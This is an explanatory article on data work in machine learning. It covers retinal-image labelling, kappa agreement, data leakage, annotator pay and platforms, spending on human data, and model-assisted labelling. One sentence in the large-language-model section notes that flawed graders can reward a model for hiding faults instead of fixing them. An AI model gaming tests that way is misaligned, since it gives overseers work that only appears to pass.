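# Data work in machine learning: what it is, why it is undervalued, and what follows from neglecting it

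## What is data work?

Data work is the work people do to create, collect, label, clean, document and maintain data. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, it produces the examples used to train and test a system. Nurses, clerks, archive curators, paid annotators, doctors and software engineers all do some of it, usually without calling it that. Its usual counterpart is model work, the designing, training and tuning of the algorithm that learns from the data.

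Data work is commonly estimated to take up most of a project's time. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) cites the research firm Cognilytica's figure of 80% of project hours. *The Craft and Coordination of Data Curation* (Thomer, Akmon and colleagues, 2022) cites up to 80% of a data scientist's day. Neither group measured this itself, so the figures are best read as a rough indication that data work takes a lot of time.

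### How a model learns from examples

In supervised learning, the simplest kind of machine learning, every training example comes with an answer, called a label. The person who attaches the label is an annotator. The model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds an example into the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection of examples this way, usually many times. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe this process for a model that grades photographs of the retina. Given an image whose severity grade is already known, the model outputs its confidence in each grade, and training gradually adjusts millions of parameters.

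Nothing in the training loop checks whether a label is correct. If a doctor marked a diseased eye as healthy, training pushes the model towards calling similar eyes healthy.

A model with that many parameters can do well on its training examples just by fitting their peculiarities, so developers hold some examples back from training. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, and a validation set to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings the training loop cannot choose, such as the resolution of the input images. They use the test set only at the end, to score the model. When many groups compare their models using the same test set and scoring rule, the set and the rule together are called a benchmark.

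Scoring a model also requires labels that developers treat as correct, which practitioners call ground truth. These labels can be less certain than the name suggests. For eye photographs, they are the opinions of a few specialists. Two common scores for a medical model are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. The model's raw output is a confidence between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to the clinic.

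### One project, from question to collection

Suppose a health service with many diabetic patients and few eye doctors wants a program to screen photographs of the back of the eye and flag patients who should see a specialist. The program checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. This project is hypothetical, but several groups have built such systems and run into difficulties at each stage.

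The team first decides what the model should predict, because "disease" is too vague to label. Krause and colleagues used an international five-point scale (none, mild, moderate, severe, proliferative). They also wanted to detect macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Diagnosing it properly generally requires stereoscopic pictures or a depth scan. They had only flat photographs, so they labelled a stand-in, hard exudates (yellowish deposits) near the centre. Their protocol defined "near" as within one disc diameter, roughly the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye, but some of their retina specialists had been using two. The panel resolved the discrepancy in discussion and rechecked every image that might show the condition. The labels still recorded exudates rather than swelling, so a model trained on them learns to find exudates.

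The next step is collection, which raises the question of data quality. Quality is better defined as fitness for a particular use than as an absence of errors, because fitness also includes coverage and context. The same photographs can be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. For example, hospital staff take sharp pictures of patients' eyes with table-mounted cameras, after drops have widened the pupils. If the health service plans to send field workers from house to house with handheld cameras and no drops, those pictures are the wrong ones for training a model.

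*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a trial of almost exactly this mismatch. Researchers took a commercial model developed with hospital-style photographs and ran it on field workers' handheld pictures of 20,489 eyes across 20 regions of India. The model flagged 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged had referable disease. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a different model, trained on field workers' handheld pictures from 20 Indian sites, that reached a sensitivity of 93.9%. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in more than their training data. The models are different, and the developers of the handheld model tested it on pictures from the same collection it was trained on, which is an easier test. Still, the gap is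 consistent with what engineers expect from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use.

### Labelling, and how to measure disagreement

Someone now has to grade the photographs, and the signs they look for are tiny. Microaneurysms, which are bulges in the smallest blood vessels, show up as red dots, but so can a speck of dust on the lens. Earlier studies cited by Krause and colleagues found that agreement between graders had a kappa of 0.40 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

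Two annotators look at the same 100 photographs. Each marks 10 as diseased, and they agree on 5 of those.

| | B: disease | B: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: disease | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no disease | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 photographs, and 90% sounds reassuring. But consider two people who never look at the pictures and each mark one in ten at random. Both will say "disease" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both will say "no disease" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They agree 82% of the time while knowing nothing. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out this chance agreement:

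κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, and the bottom is the agreement beyond chance that they would have achieved if they had agreed perfectly. Our two annotators achieved 44% of that maximum. Of the 15 photographs that at least one of them marked as diseased, both marked only 5.

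Standards differ on whether a kappa of 0.44 is good enough. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.44 is "moderate", and a usual minimum of 0.67 for drawing research conclusions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) uses a scale on which anything from 0.40 up to 0.75 is "intermediate to good". Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, the simplest of which treats each observer as tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same hundred photographs yield a kappa of 0.80. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which definition of chance it uses.

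Percentage agreement between annotators misleads most when one label is rare. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) describes a case in which three AI models were the annotators. In one category, all three labelled nearly every answer "false", so their percentage agreement was high, but kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers deserved a "true".

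After measuring the disagreement, the team must settle it. It can take the majority view of three or more graders, have a senior grader rule on the disputed cases, or, more slowly, have the graders discuss them until they reach consensus. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade alone and then adjudicate every disagreement. Each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the final consensus labeled as moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote caught 88%. The specialists identified the remaining 12% only through discussion. These figures assume that the consensus was right, but the same three specialists produced it, so strictly the figures show how much discussion changed their judgments.

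The researchers also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist assign a likely reason to each of the 193 discrepancies. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% and image artefacts for 20%. In another 16%, the graders differed over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. Other disputes, within the specialists' panel, had no established right answer. For example, the written scale does not say clearly whether a picture centred on the macula with numerous haemorrhages is moderate or severe. The panel had to sharpen the definitions as it went, so it decided some of the ground truth itself. Its members said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

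The choice of method also affected the model's evaluation, because cruder labels in the test set hid most of an improvement. Krause and colleagues raised the resolution of the model's input images and scored it on detecting mild or worse disease. The score rose by about 1% against the majority-vote labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

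The eye project's graders will work for months, so their consistency over time is also a concern. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* cites research in which annotators did worse as sessions grew longer and more repetitive, and a project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá text in which agreement fell visibly from batch to batch. Repeating a few photographs at intervals shows whether each grader still gives them the same grades.

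### Cleaning, splitting, documenting and monitoring

Cleaning means dealing with duplicates, mismatched records and unusable images, and each requires a judgment. Many of Krause and colleagues' training images came from a screening network that gave a single grade to three views of an eye. They copied that grade onto each image, knowing that a lesion might appear in only one of them, because this let the model learn from different fields of view. Deciding what to do with blurred photographs is harder. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a screening system in use rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 as ungradable, against 14.9% from younger patients. A team that deleted all such photographs from its dataset would lose those of older patients at about twice the rate.

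Splitting the data into training, validation and test sets takes a few lines of code, but a bad split can make the final score worthless. One patient contributes several pictures, which may show both eyes, different views or a repeat visit. If a random shuffle puts one view of an eye in the training set and another in the test set, the model can get the right answer by recognising that eye. This is called data leakage. The training data contain information that would not be there in real use, so the test score is too high.

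Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, measured the effect of letting one person's images appear in both the training and test sets. They used depth scans, which researchers commonly cut into flat images that differ very little from their neighbours. On a set of 3,231 retinal images from 45 people, a model reached 90% accuracy when they split the images individually, and 60% when they kept each person's images together. That was the largest gap they found; the smallest was about five percentage points. An early version of a far more popular dataset came already split into training and test sets that overlapped by 92%, and researchers overlooked this in many of the studies that used it. *Multi-class classification of central and non-central geographic atrophy using optical coherence tomography* describes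 a remedy that takes little effort, which is to group all scans by patient, assign whole patients at random (70% to training and 15% each to validation and test), then confirm that every patient appears in exactly one set.

Documentation records what the photographs cannot show, including which cameras took them, whether the pupils were dilated, who graded the images, how the graders interpreted the scale, and what the team discarded. If nobody writes down that some graders counted exudates within two disc diameters, a second team that merges these labels with its own will mix two definitions of the same disease and have no way to find out. Standard forms exist for such notes, such as datasheets for datasets.

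Data work continues after release, because cameras fall out of calibration, clinics change their procedures, and the mix of patients changes. Brant and colleagues followed a diabetic retinopathy screening system from Google and its sister company Verily that had screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. About once a quarter they drew some 400 photographs at random, and three ophthalmologists regraded each one. Across 4,537 photographs the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or worse disease. It graded the four cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. The researchers kept only images on which all three graders reached consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. They believed theirs was the first large-scale report of this kind for an approved AI device in ophthalmology, and they called the process costly.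 Buyers have reason to want such reports, since *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7%.

The stages rarely run in this order. Muldoon and colleagues, who divide the work in a similar way, describe their pipeline as an idealised workflow and note that real projects loop back and break into pieces. For example, a new camera means the team has to return to collection, and the new grades given to photographs during monitoring can serve as training labels. The stages also depend on one another, so a problem in an early stage can grow in later ones, which researchers call a data cascade.

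### What changes for large language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The correct answer is already in the text, so annotators don't have to label anything at this stage. Much of the text comes from the web. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* that such systems exist because developers could scrape billions of pages that other people had made.

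Collection here is mostly filtering. Engineers decide which pages to keep, strip out menus and spam, delete near-copies, and set the proportions of categories such as code, news and conversation. Nobody can read billions of pages, so they write rules and train small models to sort them, and one person's idea of good writing then affects the whole collection. Splitting the data is also harder. If someone posted a benchmark's questions on a forum, those questions may be in the training text, in which case the model's score will partly reflect memory. This is the same leakage problem as in the eye project, but with too much data for anyone to check all of it.

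Developers turn to human-made examples again when they want the model to be useful. Specialists write out solutions to problems, and the model trains on them much as the eye model trained on graded photographs. For preference ratings, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices and use its score to guide the first. They also build task environments, in which the model attempts a job such as repairing a faulty program and a grader marks the result. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests, or another model with a marking scheme. Its mark serves as a label and, like other labels, can be wrong. If the tests pass a program that only hides the fault, training rewards the model for hiding faults.

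People rating a whole answer have even less to guide them than people grading a retina. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports relatively modest agreement between human annotators on some dimensions and attributes it to ambiguity or subjectivity in the judgements. One dimension had the marks "below target" and "above target", which are opposite failures rather than the bottom and top of a quality scale. The usual form of kappa, a measure of agreement, that gives partial credit for near misses was therefore unsuitable for that dimension.

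Having other models do the rating helps in some tasks but not in others. The three AI annotators in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* barely agreed, with an average kappa of 0.118. *Biases in the Blind Spot* had a narrower task, judging whether a model's written reasoning mentioned a given factor. Two people reached a kappa of 0.737, and the best models came close.

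### Competing definitions

Researchers differ on who counts as doing data work. In the eye project, the ophthalmologist surely does, but the patient and the engineer who splits the files are less clear cases.

Bossen, Pine and colleagues (2019), in *Data work in healthcare*, give the broadest definition: any human activity related to creating, collecting, managing, curating, analysing, interpreting and communicating data. They were arguing against the idea that data already exists, ready to be collected. Someone has to filter and interpret even "exhaust" data, the by-product of some other process. Under this definition, nurses do data work when they note down vital signs, and so do medical scribes when they fill in the chart while the doctor attends to the patient. The definition has also been used outside healthcare. *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025) applies it to information professionals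 who contribute to Wikidata, an open database and sister project of Wikipedia. But the definition excludes almost nothing, so it can't separate data work from model work. A data scientist who fits a model is analysing data, and Bossen and colleagues list data scientists among the new data occupations.

Foster, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Data Work in Context*, define data work as turning data into action by organising, analysing, judging and deciding, a scheme they take from a 1986 model by the information scientist Robert Taylor. They focus on the trade-off between value and risk. A hospital that pools its records may treat people better but may also expose their private lives, and the balance depends on the law, the hospital's own rules and how staff handle data day to day. They explicitly exclude archiving and curation, which took up a good part of the eye team's time.

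*Who Does the Work of Data?* (Møller, Bossen and colleagues, 2020) focuses on hospital clerks. In Denmark, Møller and colleagues studied medical secretaries, who check doctors' diagnostic codes and keep the clinic's digital records up to date as patients move through it. In the United States, they describe a documentation specialist who notices that a doctor's notes on a sepsis case do not support the right code, and asks the doctor about it while the patient is still in the ward. From such cases they identify three dimensions of data work: making records meaningful, connecting digital systems, and looking after the people the data describe. They also observe that staff judge the quality of data produced for diagnosis differently from that of data produced for reimbursement, a point that applies well beyond hospitals. They explain why planners miss this work. The business case for a new Danish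 records system, for example, assumed that secretaries would become obsolete, and newly designed hospitals had no room for them. The paper is much less useful for understanding the work of people who label pictures for a model they will never see.

Muldoon and colleagues define "AI data work" as the human labour that supports machine learning by preparing and evaluating datasets and model outputs. They add that companies often outsource this work to low-paid and marginalised workers. Their definition excludes software developers and machine learning engineers, along with social media moderators whose decisions do not feed into AI production. These exclusions keep attention on a workforce that is easy to overlook, but they also mean that whether a task counts as AI data work can depend on who does it. For example, Muldoon and colleagues mention that some companies have their own engineers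 prepare datasets, work that their definition excludes.

"Data labour" overlaps with all of these. Li and colleagues define it as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". People can do it without being paid or knowing they are doing it. An annotator who labels images for a company does data labour, and so does someone who leaves a record of their searches or picks out pictures with traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human. Li and colleagues call the unaware kind "illegible" labour, and observe that people cannot withhold labour they do not know they are doing. The patient in the eye project seems to qualify if a company later sells the model. The term concerns the generation of data, so it mostly excludes later processing, such as cleaning and filtering. It may also exclude unpaid academic surveys if nobody makes money from the results.

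Data work is everything people do to make, label, clean, document and maintain the data used to train and evaluate machine learning systems. For comparing it with model work, the most useful definition is by activity rather than job title, since an engineer might do data work one day, removing duplicate photographs from a dataset, and model work the next, adjusting the network.

### Is data work a discipline?

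A discipline normally has a subject, shared methods, places to train and publish, and rough agreement about its terms. Data work gets some of these from its parent fields. Information science, the field of librarians and archivists, supplied the idea of curation, models of a dataset's life cycle, and courses for future curators. Research on computer-supported cooperative work, which studies how people work together through computers, supplied an interest in the effort that official descriptions of a job leave out. *Data Work in Memory Institutions* calls data work a core interest of that community.

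Thomer and colleagues studied the work itself most closely, at the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), an American archive that holds data from more than 16,000 social science studies. They interviewed 37 staff in 2019 and 2020 and analysed almost three years of curators' time logs. The curators spent 27% of about 48,000 logged hours checking quality, 26% transforming the data, 12% planning, and another 12% writing documentation and catalogue records. These shares are approximate because a program that was 75% accurate categorised the log entries.

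ICPSR has written standards and defined levels of curation, but Thomer and colleagues conclude that applying them takes craft, and that curators' methods vary even when the results meet the standard. In interviews, curators described starting by getting a sense of the whole dataset, in one case by scrolling through the frequencies of every variable. Some wrote the catalogue record first and others last. They departed from a standard when it would have hidden something users needed, and a long-serving curator dismissed a rule on capital letters in labels as "somebody's preference". The study also found that some project managers and directors thought the job was simple. It covers only one archive, which is unusually large and well organised, and it relied on interviews and logs without observing anyone at work. Still, if curators need this much judgement where the rules are most developed,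 those in a small team with no rules are unlikely to need less.

A field can rely on craft knowledge and still be a discipline, as surgery does. A bigger obstacle is that much of the knowledge in data work is specific to one kind of data. Thomer and colleagues compared their list of tasks with one from the earth sciences and found that ICPSR's curators spend considerable time attaching the wording of survey questions to variables, a task that earth scientists do not need. In the eye project, the person who can tell a microaneurysm from dust has trained in ophthalmology, and the person who knows to split the data by patient has trained in statistics or computing.

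The term "data work" is best established in healthcare research, where the literature is growing and still unsettled. *Data work and practices in healthcare* (Bertelsen, Bossen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 papers, called the field "emerging", found its publications spread over multiple venues, and asked for more precise definitions of data work. *Working with Data in Healthcare* (Bossen, Knudsen and Pedersen, 2025) found 90 papers and grouped them under four themes: collaboration, power and politics, changing roles, and problems with the data. The two reviews share three authors, so they largely reflect one group's view at two dates.

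The call for a more precise definition of data work has so far led to a wider range of definitions. In the special issue introduced by *Constructing Healthy Data* (Bertelsen, Bossen and colleagues, 2025), *Data Work in Healthcare* (Sveinbjarnarson, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) sorts data work by whether it serves the intrinsic quality of data, their fit to a context, or how easily people can read and access them. *Making Health Data Infrastructures* (Thunes, Kempton and Grisot, 2025) instead treats data work as building infrastructure, the effort that turns data from something people work on into something that supports their work. Both proposals are sensible, but they would lead to different accounts of the field.

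Machine learning also has a gap in its shared methods. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* cites an analysis of more than 100 papers introducing language datasets, which found that the papers routinely under-reported how label quality was checked. Curation can fairly be called a profession because it has standards, courses and archives. Data work as a whole is better described as a subject that several disciplines study, and as a part of many people's jobs for which few of them have trained.

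## Who does data work, and on what terms?

People hired for other jobs do much of the data work. Engineers write the scripts that remove duplicates, and researchers label the first few hundred examples to see whether a labelling scheme works. Nurses record vital signs between other duties, and medical secretaries correct diagnostic codes while running a clinic. They get no extra pay for complete records, and keeping them takes time from the rest of the job. A nurse on a busy ward has good reason to fill in the fields that matter for treatment and skip the one that only a future model would use. Health workers on field visits have the same reason to skip extra data requested for an AI project.

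Other people do data work for a living. Their work is popularly called "microwork" or "ghost work". Jeff Bezos introduced the term "microwork" in 2006 when he presented Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. His example was paying someone a penny to say whether a photo contained a human. "Ghost work" comes from a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who used it for the hard-to-see human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems. Muldoon and colleagues find both terms too broad for the study of AI, because they also cover consumer surveys, translation and answering customers' chat messages. The terms also suggest a person alone at home with a laptop, although many data workers sit in an office with a supervisor.

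### Six kinds of institution

Muldoon and colleagues sort the organisations that arrange this work into six types, based on whether the workers are self-employed or employees, whether the organisation specialises in AI data, and whether it is part of the company building the AI system.

| | Self-employed crowd workers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside company with many services | Generalist platform, such as Mechanical Turk | Generalist outsourcing firm |
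| Outside company specialising in AI data | AI data platform, such as Appen | AI data outsourcing firm, such as Sama or CloudFactory |
| The AI company itself | Internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | In-house data team |

On a generalist platform such as Mechanical Turk, a customer posts thousands of small tasks that any registered worker can take, sometimes for a few cents each. The customer can refuse to pay for poor answers but usually can't send them back for correction, and workers are rarely trained for the task. Specialised platforms may require a course before giving workers harder tasks, such as marking objects in three-dimensional laser scans. Outsourcing firms charge more but provide supervised staff, tighter security and a contact for complaints about faulty batches. Internal platforms work much like generalist ones, except that outside agencies recruit the workers and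 have them sign confidentiality agreements. In-house teams know the project best, but salaries in the United States or Europe make them expensive for large jobs, so companies often use them for a pilot and send most of the work elsewhere.

The typology draws on a literature review and on fieldwork the group has done since 2010. The most detailed fieldwork took place in April and May 2023 at three Sama offices in Nairobi, Kenya, and Gulu, Uganda. The researchers watched people work, attended presentations by management and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama kept a record of each worker's skills so it could staff large projects quickly. Every project had to reach at least 95% accuracy, and some customers building self-driving vehicles asked for 98% or 99%, which put extra pressure on the annotators. Quality analysts, many of them former annotators who had received a small raise, checked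 the work before the customer did.

From this they built what they call the AI data pipeline, which runs from collection through curation, annotation, quality assurance and model training to evaluating the model and correcting its output. Annotation takes the most time and is the main thing customers buy. Sama's staff also did some collection, for example by searching the web to find out whether a product was on sale in a given country. Platform workers seldom do curation, because choosing which images are worth labelling requires seeing the whole dataset. Customers' own engineers nearly always train the model, so the people who know the labels best are usually absent when it starts making errors.

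Muldoon and colleagues conclude that outsourcing firms can deliver better data than platforms. This is plausible because a supervisor can return a batch and explain what was wrong with it. But they studied one outsourcing firm closely, partly through what its managers told them, and did not directly compare label quality between firms and platforms. They also note that their pipeline comes from work on images and would look different for text or sound.

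### Pay and conditions

GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency, reports pay as low as $1.50 to $2 an hour for data workers in poorer countries. It also repeats a comparison from 2023, when contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for tasks supporting the development of ChatGPT and workers in Kenya earned under $2 for similar tasks. These are reported cases, mostly from journalists and earlier studies, and nobody has a reliable average. The publication also covers social media moderators and doesn't always make clear which of its harsher findings apply to annotators.

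Contracts often last less than six months. In Kenya, according to GIZ, some employers set them to expire just before the worker would qualify for regular benefits. Software measures the time workers spend on each item and flags pauses. Bonuses can make up 50 to 70% of total pay, and a worker who falls below the threshold loses them. In the Philippines, when one member of a team misses a target, some firms penalise the whole team, including by cancelling days off. Confidentiality agreements discourage workers from describing any of this to outsiders.

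Muldoon and colleagues found a more stable workforce at Sama, where a large share of the staff had stayed for three to five years or longer. Both accounts may be right, because a person can spend years at one firm on a series of short contracts, and a firm that gives researchers access may not be typical.

Specialists are at the other end of the pay scale. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment company, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and bankers to write and grade tasks for AI developers. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch article from late 2025, reports rates of up to $200 an hour, roughly a hundred times the lowest rates in Kenya. Education explains only part of this gap. GIZ says that data workers in poorer countries are mostly aged 20 to 35, and that a significant proportion are graduates who could not find other work. A Kenyan graduate competes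 with many others for tasks that need little training, while fewer people can offer an AI company a tax lawyer's reasoning.

The headline rate is also a poor guide to what a typical specialist earns. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of it to contractors, according to a financial document that The Information obtained, as reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Those payments come to about $2.3 million a day, which fits the figure of more than $2 million a day in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. About 30,000 professionals work on the platform each week, according to a 2026 feature from The Verge excerpted by beSpacific. They therefore earn an average of around $530 a week, which is less than three hours' work at $200 an hour. Most of them must be working very few hours, earning far less than the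 top rate, or both.

The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of these workers for that feature, which Longreads describes as documenting low-paying, precarious labour. Fast workers with the right expertise can make decent money, but projects end and productivity scores are opaque. Some of Mercor's contractors complained to Bloomberg's reporters about intrusive surveillance. So a lawyer in New York can earn a hundred times as much as an annotator in Nairobi, and both can still worry about when the work will stop and what the software is recording.

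Some workers do not fit neatly into any of the six types. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets drivers label data through the company. The company also offers drivers in the United States similar tasks, such as recording their voices.

### What AI companies spend on human data

There are no good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with those suppliers.

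The suppliers' revenues are somewhat better known. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. Meta then absorbed most of the company, and several competing developers largely stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see what data they wanted. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Surge AI was earning nearly $1 billion a year in revenue. Mercor's revenue in June 2026 was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

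*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mercor reports gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors. The company's gross margin was about 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. If about 30,000 people work in a given week, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts are active that week.

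A growing share of the money goes to task environments for training models. Barber and Denain gathered prices for the research group Epoch AI by interviewing 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product such as the messaging program Slack. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access. According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025, but the amount it actually spent is not public.

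Spending on data is still modest compared with spending on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, about as much as the rough estimate for the whole industry's data spending in 2025. ddkang argues in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data probably costs more than compute, and that labelling costs grew 88-fold while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. But that comparison includes only the compute used for training, whereas the Anthropic figure covers all compute and infrastructure. The 88-fold growth also comes largely from Mercor, which had started from almost nothing, and ddkang does not expect it to continue.

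For a single task, the costs of buying it and running it are closer. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. A developer that saves $500 by buying a badly made task may waste several times as much running it.

### How the terms of work affect the data

Suppose a platform pays two cents for each labelled photograph. A worker who spends ten seconds on each one earns $7.20 an hour. If a blurred photograph needs a full minute, the rate falls to $1.20 an hour. The piece rate therefore discourages care on the photographs where care would help most. A worker under those terms will sensibly give the most likely answer and move on, and the dataset will not record that the label was uncertain.

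Vague instructions can also hide disagreements about what to label. In the eye project, "near the centre of the retina" meant one disc diameter to some specialists and two to others. They discovered this because they sat on a panel together. Ten thousand platform workers given the same instruction would each pick a meaning, and no one would learn that they had picked different ones. If most picked the wrong one, a majority vote would favour their incorrect labels.

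Outsourcing firms can take cases the instructions don't cover to the customer, as quality staff at Sama could, and the customer could then change the instructions. Annotators on generalist platforms often have nobody to ask. GIZ found problems in offices too. Complaints get lost between layers of managers, and annotators in Africa described outlining objects without knowing what the dataset was for. An annotator who knows the outlines are for a braking system can guess that a half-hidden child matters more than a half-hidden bin.

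Accuracy targets can also distort the labels. A target of 98% is reasonable for outlining parked cars in good light, but not for a task like grading retinas, where each specialist working alone missed about a fifth of the cases the panel later agreed on. Workers who lose a bonus for disagreeing with the checker will learn to give the label they expect the checker to choose. Their agreement scores will rise, but the dataset will lose anything they noticed that the checker missed.

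Experiments on pay have had mixed results. In a well-known 2009 study, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put pictures from a traffic camera in order. Higher-paid workers did more of the work but were no more accurate. In a 2024 study, Johann Laux and colleagues divided 307 annotators into six groups with different instructions and pay. Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards, and extra pay also improved accuracy. The group with both clear rules and extra pay did best, at 87.5% accuracy. Clear rules improved accuracy more cheaply than extra pay did. Together, the experiments suggest that higher pay increases effort, but that more effort improves labels only when workers can tell what a better label would be.

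Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, go further and argue that relying on money alone can make data worse. They start from a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. The experimenters promised some of them a reward, surprised others with one, and gave the rest nothing. Later, with no reward on offer, the children who had expected one spent significantly less time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward also received slightly lower ratings. Santy and colleagues think something similar happens on data platforms, where workers lose interest, the platform adds incentives and controls, and workers respond by putting speed first. Splitting work into tasks that take seconds makes this worse, because it removes the parts that require thought. They contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, whose unpaid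 contributors produce some of the most useful text for training models.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The children liked drawing before anyone paid them, whereas few people would draw boxes around cars for fun, so an annotator has much less enjoyment to lose. Wikipedia's volunteers also choose their own subjects, and a hospital can't wait for volunteers to take an interest in its photographs. Nor does the argument justify paying $2 an hour. It does seem right about shortcuts, which can leave a customer who paid for human writing with a language model's output. In a 2023 study that Santy and colleagues cite, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them had used a language model to do it.

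Better pay has not removed the problem. A researcher at an AI start-up asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be sure that well-paid contractors were "not just using LLMs". Several of their interviewees found recruiting experts easier than managing them and checking their work.

### How much of the work do models do?

Language models now do much of the simple labelling. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes how developers came to rely less on large labelled datasets once models could learn from raw text, and how suppliers moved into rating answers and then into building environments. Outsourcing firms also use models to draft labels that people correct. Sama advertises a two- to fourfold gain in efficiency, and CloudFactory claims labelling is five times as fast. Both companies sell the service, and neither figure accounts for the errors people miss because a draft looked right.

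How accurate a model is as a labeller depends heavily on the task. In the previous section's examples, models came close to human agreement on one narrow task and barely agreed with each other on another. Agreement between models also needs more caution than agreement between people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three annotators each get 80% of labels right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

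0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting raises accuracy to almost 90%. If the three annotators are copies of one model that always fails on the same photographs, they agree perfectly and accuracy stays at 80%. Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. A team can only find out where its models fall by comparing their labels with ones that people have checked.

Automation has gone furthest in curation and in software tasks. Santy and colleagues mention DataComp-LM, a collection of web text whose filters discard 99% of the raw data. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated system for producing coding tasks that starts from 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and the system runs the project's tests before and after the change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before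 the change, every failing test passes afterwards, and no other test breaks. That leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the proposed changes. Another system, SWE-smith, plants faults in working programs and keeps the faults that break a test.

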